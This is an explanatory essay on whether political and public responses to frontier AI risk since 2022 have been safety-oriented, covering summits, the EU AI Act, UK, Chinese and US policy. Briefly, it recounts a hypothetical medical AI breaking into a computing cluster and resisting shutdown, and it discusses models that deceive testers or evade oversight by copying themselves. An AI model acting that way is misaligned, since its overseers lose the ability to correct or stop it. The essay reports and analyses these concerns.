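# How governments, political parties and the public have responded to frontier AI risk, and whether the response has been unusually safety-oriented

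## What is the claim, and how could it be tested?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them. The models are large neural networks, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A developer trains the network on huge amounts of text, images and computer code, then trains it further to follow instructions. The model can then write programs, answer medical questions or operate other software. The developer does not program these abilities directly, and often cannot predict exactly which ones a new model will have.

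Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from frontier AI models. The harm could come through misuse, as when someone uses a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, or through loss of control, where a model pursues a goal its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it in time. The term excludes job losses, electricity prices, copyright and biased hiring software. These issues matter and drive a good deal of AI politics, but a government can deal with all of them without making a catastrophe less likely. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, but that is a separate question from whether governments have responded to the worry.

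OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and governments, parties and voters have been reacting since. Some observers think the response has been faster, less partisan and more safety-oriented than anyone had reason to expect. Here, a safety-oriented response means one that aims to prevent harm from frontier AI, rather than to promote the industry or address AI's other effects. Other observers see early promises withdrawn, weak laws and a growing party divide. The favourable view is interesting mainly because many people who worried about AI before 2022 had expected nearly the opposite.

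### The expectation that nobody would react in time

The best-known statement of that expectation is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published five years before ChatGPT was released. It set out to explain why people who planned to start worrying about AI "later" would never do so. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at practically any intellectual task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, publicised the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

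Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They gave students a questionnaire and let smoke into the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others look alarmed, so everyone sees a room full of calm people. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people to leave, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish walking out.

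Yudkowsky argues that there will be many signs that AGI is near but no clear alarm. People about to make a breakthrough often don't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. AI researchers, Yudkowsky says, judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels, and it will always feel hard because they are paid to do the hard parts. People will therefore be able to dispute every sign. If a general panic came anyway, he expected it to be "set off by a Hollywood movie, and focused on relatively trivial dangers". He also did not expect institutions to improve under pressure. His law of continued failure holds that a system which has already failed massively will not suddenly behave intelligently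 at the next shock.

The essay mostly addresses people who were putting off work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), and its central claim is about shared knowledge of timing rather than legislation. A parliament could pass an AI law while experts still disagree about whether AGI is five years away or fifty, and this would not contradict the claim. The parts of the essay that events since 2022 can help test are its remarks about panic and institutions.

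*The next decades might be wild* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, is far more concrete. It tells a decade-by-decade story of how AI might develop, and readers were commenting on it by 15 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. In an example of misuse set in the 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's model and publish it, and someone else uses it to create a lethal virus, which they release at Dubai airport. Around a thousand people die, and the outbreak stops there only because the virus kills its hosts faster than it spreads. Legislators pass nothing major, and after a week the public has forgotten. In an example of loss of control, a medical AI breaks into a computing cluster, tries to recruit strangers online for an experiment and resists shutdown until people physically destroy the facility. Other incidents do billions of dollars of damage and stay in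 the news for a few days, like an oil spill or a crypto scam.

In Hobbhahn's story, politicians in the 2020s deal with scams, privacy complaints and liability disputes, and rarely address the long-term risks. AI safety becomes part of the culture wars. The left wants it to focus on inequality and access, while the right wants it to focus on cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and the freedom of companies, and everyone adds provisions to a bill to audit models. Later the public demands regulation, as it did of banks after 2008, and governments pass laws that "basically achieve nothing". The number of AI laws alone would therefore not be evidence against his story. Hobbhahn had low confidence in the details, and in April 2023 he revised the pace, which he then expected to be faster.

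The philosopher Stefan Schubert found such forgetting implausible. People understand oil spills, he replied, so one spill does not make them expect a string of worse ones. A serious AI accident would come from a technology that is new, poorly understood and more powerful every year, so he expected it to frighten people more. In 2016 he had described a more general "sleepwalk bias", in which forecasters underrate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. One reason is that extending a trend is easier than reasoning about the response to it. Another is that people mix up predicting a disaster with warning of one. Readers pointed to climate change and ruined fisheries, where early warnings did not prevent the damage. These cases do not refute Schubert, who had claimed only a tendency, but trading examples from memory cannot settle much.

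### Barnett's case for an attentive society

In late 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, developed Schubert's doubt into a full argument. He said that much writing on AI risk assumes humanity will pay little attention to the danger and will adopt no substantial safety rules unless a small group of worried researchers somehow changes the situation radically. He called this "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and argued against it.

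Barnett traced the assumption to a scenario for how AI would arrive, which Yudkowsky had described in a 2011 debate. A small team working in a basement has a deep insight and sets off an explosion of machine intelligence within weeks or hours, so legislators would have nothing to notice beforehand. Barnett thought that by 2023 this scenario, taken literally, had become very unlikely. One commenter objected that the basement illustrated how few insights AGI might need and was never a forecast of who would build it.

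As evidence, Barnett listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the British government's AI safety summit, a statement in which leading AI scientists warned of human extinction, a congressional hearing on AI risk with talk of legislation to follow, heavy press coverage of language models, and an open letter that called for a pause in building larger ones. He was struck that all this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects. The timing persuaded him that the new models had prompted the response, more than any special push from effective altruists (members of a movement, prominent in AI safety, that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good).

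Of the six items on the list, two are acts of governments, one is legislators talking, and three show concern among scientists, campaigners and journalists. None is a statute. Safety organisations arranged both the statement and the open letter, so those two are weak evidence for the claim that the reaction needed no special push.

Barnett did not rest everything on the list, though. He gave three reasons to expect regulation by default:

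- People think ahead, and they often (though not always) rely on well-informed experts.
- AI capabilities will grow continuously and visibly over years, which leaves time to study individual models and demonstrate how they fail.
- Not wanting AI to kill everyone is a natural thing to care about, and needs no special philosophy.

The second reason matters most, because if capabilities jump suddenly, there is no time for study and the other two reasons are worth much less. Several commenters made roughly this point, and one thought the decisive stretch of progress was most likely to take months.

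Barnett concluded from these three reasons that there was a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. The worry is that a model could behave well during testing and differently afterwards. His examples of what would count were running the model in a simulation, questioning it after altering its internal parameters, using a second model as a lie detector, and inspecting the model's inner workings for hidden motives. He did not claim that any of these methods would be foolproof. He raised his estimate to about 75 to 94% if AI transformed the world before 2035. People could disagree about whether a given rule is "sensible", and the deadline is distant enough that the forecast will stay open for years.

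Barnett concluded that advocates should work more on the quality of rules than on whether rules exist. He pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. One provision made it illegal to bypass copy protection even for people who infringed no copyright, and some critics say it discouraged cryptography research. Well-meaning legislators can write such provisions when they do not understand the technology, and Barnett worried more about hasty, badly designed AI rules than about having none.

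### The reply that none of this "just happened"

Several commenters thought he had missed the cause. One wrote that people, many of them from the AI safety community, had put a huge amount of effort into these policies, which did not "just happen", and that the lesson was to do more of what had worked.

Another commenter proposed testing this by looking at places where those advocates had little influence. China had begun regulating recommendation algorithms and deepfakes by 2022, and then required developers of generative AI to test what their models produce. The European Union had drafted its AI Act before fears of an AI catastrophe were widespread. Governments evidently regulate AI without prompting from people who fear extinction. But the commenter also thought that such people had influenced key parts of Biden's order, and that without them the order would have looked more like the *Blueprint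 for an AI Bill of Rights*, an earlier White House document about issues such as discrimination and privacy.

This seems the most useful point in the exchange, because it separates two possible effects of advocacy. Advocacy may make little difference to whether AI rules appear but a large difference to what they address. Barnett agreed that there was plenty of demand for regulation for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. He denied encouraging complacency, and said he saw little value in predicting what would happen without the advocates, since they would almost certainly intervene.

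Others doubted that the response amounted to much. One commenter gave a 40% chance that by late 2025 respected safety people from different camps would clearly call the executive order largely unhelpful or disappointing. Another said that little short of a complete stop to AI development would reduce their alarm. A third pointed to tobacco and asbestos, whose producers went decades before regulation seriously impeded them. These commenters were looking at much the same events as Barnett, and much of their disagreement was over what should count as a response.

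### Five tests

Some parts of the claim could be true and others false, so the table splits it into five. For each part, it lists what we would expect under Barnett's argument and under Hobbhahn's story.

| Test | Question | Barnett | Hobbhahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | How soon do binding rules follow the technology? | Rules arrive as powerful systems spread | Officials pass no foundational law in the 2020s |
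| Aim | Do the measures address frontier AI risk or something else? | Governments share many of the worries, including loss of control | Narrower problems crowd out long-term risk |
| Force | Do the measures bind companies, and does anyone enforce them? | Real requirements for the most powerful models | Companies quickly game the rules |
| Durability | Do the measures last? | Rules grow stricter as capabilities grow | Attention moves on within days |
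| Party division | Do the parties and their voters split? | No clear prediction | A culture war |

Speed can be measured by regulatory lag, the time between a technology becoming feasible or widely used and the first binding rules on it. Aim is best judged by what a measure requires somebody to do, since titles and speeches don't bind anyone. Force depends on both whether a measure is legally binding and whether a regulator ever applies it. Durability depends on whether a measure is repealed or weakened in less visible ways, such as by a delayed start date or staff losses at the agency responsible.

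The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a survey question. If 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans want mandatory safety tests, the gap is 8 points. Polarisation is the growth of party division over time, and it can happen among voters or politicians without happening among both. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or set priorities, whatever their opinion on it. A small party gap on a low-salience question may only mean that nobody has yet given voters a reason to take sides.

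A newspaper could call two countries leaders in AI safety even though their responses fail different tests. Suppose that four months after a powerful model comes out, one country's parliament votes unanimously to make every chatbot label its output as machine-made, and a regulator collects heavy fines from companies that don't comply. The law is quick, forceful and free of party division, but it fails on aim because it does nothing about pathogens or runaway systems. In the other country, the government persuades every frontier company to promise to check new models for help with biological weapons. That promise does well on speed of reaction and aim but fails on force, and regulatory lag can't yet be measured because there is no binding rule. If the next government lets the promise lapse, it also fails on durability.

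### Unusual compared with what?

The word "unusually" also requires a comparison. To judge whether a lag of three years is short, one has to know how long cars, aircraft or nuclear power went without binding rules. Similarly, a party gap of 8 points has to be judged against the gaps on issues such as abortion, climate or vaccines. The result for speed, however, depends on which technologies one picks and on whether the lag is measured from when a technology first works or from when many people use it. The result for party division depends on the year, because issues that now split the parties did not always do so. There is no similarly simple comparison for aim, force and durability, so the evidence has to come from the text of the measures and from what governments later did with them.

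Barnett expected society to regulate AI "just as we have done for many previous technologies", so he saw regulation as the ordinary outcome. If governments have treated AI much as they treated aviation or medicines, he was broadly right, and those who call the response unusual are wrong. Whether the response is adequate is a separate question, because the commenter who wanted a complete stop could agree that governments had moved faster than ever before and still think they had done almost nothing.

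## What have governments outside the United States done?

Barnett's list of evidence from late 2023 included a British summit on AI safety, the first of four. Participants at each summit endorsed a joint text. The texts are not binding, but they roughly show what governments were willing to say together about frontier AI risk and how long they remained willing to say it.

### Four summits

The table's last column gives a rough word count of the passages about frontier models and their risks. The Seoul summit produced three documents, and its row covers the longest, a statement by ministers.

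| Summit | Signatories | US | UK | China | Share on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly half |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | More than a third |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

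*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or failures of control. The signatories made modest promises to study the risks together, write policies suited to each country and meet again. On the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers. The British chair reported in *Safety Testing* (2023) that they backed cooperation between governments and companies.

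The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises of the series. In the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers say a model could pose severe risks if it were able to help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Companies also agreed to write and follow frameworks for keeping the risks of their frontier systems tolerable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese startup Zhipu AI among them.

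The Paris statement does not include the thresholds. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), one paragraph of fewer than 70 words deals with trust and safety. In it, the signatories praise the two earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments, and promise to keep addressing one kind of risk, namely risks to the integrity of information. The rest of the statement is about access to AI, jobs, energy and development.

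The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit statement, which Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, treated as a bad sign for global AI safety. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The refusal is weaker evidence of a retreat from safety than it looks, because the statement contained so little about frontier risk. The disappearance of the Seoul thresholds seems to be stronger evidence.

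The Delhi declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with its list of endorsers, contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk". Its short section on "secure and trusted AI" recognises voluntary measures led by industry and a shared library of technical tools. Companies again made voluntary commitments, but the first concerned evidence on AI use and jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom and China signed both the Delhi declaration and the earlier Bletchley text, which warned of catastrophe. In between, China did not join the Seoul statement, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not join the Paris one.

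Part of the explanation may be that more countries attended. Most of those that joined after Seoul have no frontier developers, and their governments have good reason to care more about getting access to AI. Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Delhi was the first summit of the series in the Global South. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) raises the option of having a core group of leading AI nations take the main decisions, partly because a smaller group could agree on more. But the larger attendance cannot explain everything, because nothing prevented the countries that drafted the Seoul thresholds from publishing them separately.

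The one lasting product of the summit series is a scientific report on advanced AI, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and an interim version came out at Seoul. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared in time for Delhi, with a foreword by the British minister for AI. The report gives governments a shared account of the evidence but does not oblige them to act on it.

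### The G7 stops talking about safety

The Group of Seven (G7), made up of seven rich democracies and the EU, went through a similar change. Kraus (2025) compared almost a decade of its AI documents in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare. The early documents, from 2016 to 2018, were mostly enthusiastic, with some mention of privacy, bias and misuse. After ChatGPT came out, the G7 set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which in 2023 produced a voluntary code of conduct asking developers to test their models for biological threats and the ability to self-replicate. The 2024 documents discussed both benefits and risks.

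In June 2025, G7 leaders issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that did not use the word "safety". The main concerns it raised were the strain on power grids and the danger that some people would miss out on the technology. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) likewise found that the governance of leading models was mostly absent from the agenda.

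Kraus saw the same pattern at NATO and among companies. NATO planned to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some extra risk to do so. Companies made a pledge on AI and elections at the Munich Security Conference, but let it expire at the end of 2024 without replacing it.

A missing word in a statement about prosperity proves little by itself, and several of Kraus's other examples, including the elections pledge, concern harms outside frontier AI risk. The stronger evidence is that in 2023 the same group of governments asked companies to test for the dangers it left out two years later. Kraus also listed exceptions, such as joint testing by national institutes and a first AI dialogue between Britain and China, though he thought they were becoming rarer.

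He argued that the change of administration in Washington mattered a great deal because other governments wanted to avoid a quarrel with President Trump. But he thought it could not explain why France had turned against rules for general-purpose models a year before Trump's election. He attributed that to competition with the United States and China, lobbying, and the hope of building a national AI industry.

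### The European Union writes the strictest law

The French reversal took place during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 and sorted AI systems by use. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and to set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as selecting job applicants. A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because it has no single use. In 2022, France itself proposed widening the Act to cover such models.

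About 18 months later, France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for self-regulation instead. Kraus connects this with Mistral, a French AI company founded in 2023. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and in December 2023 the negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

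Since 2 August 2025 every developer that brings out a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model, and the Commission can designate other models too. The developer must then:

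- notify the Commission;
- test the model, including by deliberately attacking it;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties still apply to it. The Act is the closest any government outside the United States has come to turning the concerns raised at the Bletchley summit into law, although the EU was already negotiating it before the summit.

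In 2025 the political mood turned against the Act. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the EU began retreating on AI rules during the Paris summit. The Commission withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm from AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the Act.

The result was the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. As the *National Law Review* reported that month, the package postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. A critic who cares about biased hiring software can fairly call the delay a serious retreat. But the EU kept the duties for general-purpose models in force, and those matter most for frontier AI risk.

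On paper, these rules give the Commission considerable power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties were already law before that date, but the Commission could not punish a developer for ignoring them. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell how strict it will be. Its first dispute with a large American company will be a much better test than the text of the rules.

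Other democracies have chosen lighter laws. Japan's 2025 statute mainly promotes AI. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, imposes risk-management duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, though some commentators called it far friendlier to innovation than the EU's.

### The United Kingdom tests models but has no law

Unlike the EU, Britain built technical expertise first and put off legislation. In early 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. In a statement to Parliament, ministers called Britain's the first in the world. The United States founded one the same month, and Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for their own. In late 2024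 these countries formed an international network with several others.

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) described the changes as part of a wider retreat, and Kraus pointed out that the institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The government did narrow the remit, as both say, but the institute's work on frontier AI risk was always its work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Dropping other subjects does not weaken that work and may have made the institute's aim more precise.

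The institute's weak point is that it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so it depends on companies agreeing to give it access. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won, the government kept delaying a bill while it published a plan to exploit AI's economic opportunities. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a comprehensive one.

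A Conservative government founded the institute about three years ago, and Labour has kept it. The government still promises legislation but has not delivered it.

### China has binding rules, mostly about content

China began to regulate AI earlier than most countries and has kept adding rules. Regulations on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on deepfakes in January 2023 and on generative AI in August 2023. Companies that offer the public a chatbot that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithm. The output of any public chatbot must be consistent with "core socialist values". Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and rules for AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, as the *South China Morning Post* reported.

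These rules have more force than anything in Britain because they bind companies and a regulator can keep a product off the market. They aim mainly at political control, but also address fraud, privacy and the effects of AI on users. They do not focus on whether a model could escape its operators' control or help someone make a pathogen.

The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, covers loss of control and misuse for weapons of mass destruction, but it is non-binding guidance. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks, without specifying tests for frontier developers.

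China's content rules are still relevant to frontier risk. Companies already submit to checks before they release a chatbot, and officials could add tests for dangerous capabilities to those checks much more easily than Britain could build such a system from nothing. It is hard to judge from outside whether they will. China also wants more influence over how the world governs AI. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) reported after that summer's international meetings that it aims to build an alternative set of institutions.

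### Washington and Beijing start talking

The largest recent change is in relations between China and the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement on 24 September 2026, the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quoted both versions of the announcement. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was promised "by November 2026" in the White House version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version.

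Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about and assign technical staff to the work. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computer systems in either country without authorisation. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

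On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on official Chinese accounts.

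Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation, but reported no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

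The presidents discussed AI by the deadline, but their conversation may not count as the exchange that was due. Reports of the meeting do not describe a separate session of the new dialogue, an agreed testing practice or a working incident channel. The dialogue aims to address issues central to frontier AI risk, but so far it has no force.

It also looks doubtful that the new dialogue will last. President Biden also discussed AI with Xi, agreed with him on limiting its role in nuclear decisions, and sent officials to talks in Geneva, but Kraus listed Biden's international efforts among those that seemed to have fizzled or lost priority under Trump. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that Beijing threatened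 to respond. Still, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and two months later he announced some. Vague promises are also normal at the start of a dialogue between rivals.

### A retreat, or a move into institutions and law?

People who see a retreat from safety rely mostly on governments' joint statements, and that evidence gives them a good case. Governments that had warned of catastrophe in 2023 were signing texts about growth and access by 2026, and nobody delivered the thresholds promised in Seoul. Another reading is that the declarations were a first step, and that the serious work has since moved to testing institutes, scientific reports and the EU's legal duties. On this view, a bland statement from Delhi matters little because model testing was never going to happen at summits.

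The evidence suggests that the institutions mostly did not need the summit declarations. Britain had funded its taskforce months before the Bletchley summit, and the EU's rules came out of a negotiation that began in 2021. Both survived the change in tone at the Paris summit. Hobbhahn's account, in which attention moves on and nothing remains, therefore does not fit Europe well.

But the second reading is easy to overstate. Outside the EU and South Korea, the measures that deal most directly with frontier AI risk are still voluntary or advisory. Participants in the discussion that Tabassi and colleagues summarised generally thought the world needed independent evaluators beyond the existing institutes. National bodies acting separately also cannot set a shared threshold. If Britain considers a model too dangerous to release and another country does not, the developer can release it from the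 other country.

Most of the best general-purpose models come from American and Chinese companies. European law applies to these companies only because they want to sell in Europe. Kraus reported in 2025 that the Trump administration was lobbying against the AI Act's implementation, and the effect of the EU's rules will depend partly on how strongly the US government opposes them.

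## What has the US federal government done?

Many of the leading frontier AI companies are American, so the United States can regulate them at home, while Europe has to do so from abroad. President Biden placed one binding duty on the developers of the most powerful models, and President Trump removed it less than 15 months later. Since then, members of Congress have proposed a growing number of safety bills, but none has passed, and the White House has relied on voluntary agreements.

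### Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, but only under powers that Congress has already granted, and a later president can cancel it.

Most of the order set agencies to work on subjects such as hiring, housing, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The duties for frontier developers were a small part of it. They applied to companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. The companies had to tell the Commerce Department:

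- what they were training or planned to train, and how they secured the process;
- who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and how they guarded them against theft;
- how the model performed in "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of it.

The order defined the models it covered partly by three dangers: helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These are the core of frontier AI risk, so this part of the order was very well targeted. Its requirements were weaker. A company had to report its test results, but the order did not make it run any tests, and no official gained the power to stop a release.

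The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industries important to national defence. Some Republicans and industry groups objected that Congress had never meant the statute for this purpose. The Commerce Department sent out a first round of questions in early 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

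Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. This ended the reporting duty and removed the basis for the unfinished rule. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and drop whatever conflicted with American dominance in AI.

A fair amount of Biden's AI policy survived. Agencies kept much of the technical guidance they had written, and Trump ordered a revision of Biden's rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA rather than dropping them. The Commerce Department also kept its AI Safety Institute and the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The agreements were voluntary, so they did not depend on Biden's order and remained in place after the binding part of his policy ended.

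### What the Trump administration kept

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and suspected that large companies asking for safety rules wanted to keep out competitors. He added that not all safety concerns should be dismissed.

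In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Like Britain's institute, it changed its name more than its work on frontier AI risk.

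The administration's main policy document, the AI Action Plan, followed in July. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government rather than the private sector. Much of it concerns removing regulations, building data centres and exporting American technology. But it also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and recommended research into how models work internally and how to control them. It called for screening customers who buy synthetic DNA, preparing for AI incidents, and creating a centre for companies and the government to share information about AI threats. The plan dropped misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

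The plan included much more safety work than Vance's speech alone would have suggested. But it did not require developers to do anything, and the testing centre it mainly relied on for that work has since had a bad year.

CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It had also been renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred term. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to a summary of the Associated Press's reporting in *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale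 do të raportojë* (24-ore).

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, quotes a White House official who blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check what it found or whether anybody in the government listened.

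### The fight over state laws

The administration has put much more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. The tech industry wants pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject, because companies would rather follow one set of rules than many. Its trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI.

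In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, without offering any federal safety rules to replace them. In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Republican Marsha Blackburn first agreed with him on a five-year version with some exceptions, then changed her mind and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to delete the moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

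Blackburn argued that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children, artists and online privacy. Other Republicans, such as Josh Hawley, objected to favouring large tech companies at the expense of the states. Democrats mostly talked about consumers, children, fraud and deepfakes. The vote is therefore good evidence that senators from both parties did not want to leave AI without rules, but little evidence of concern about frontier AI risk, which played only a small part in the debate. Opposition was also weaker than the tally suggests, because even Cruz voted to delete the moratorium after his deal with Blackburn collapsed.

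Supporters of pre-emption have kept trying since:

- In late 2025 House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach it to the annual defence bill, and failed.
- On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds.
- On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
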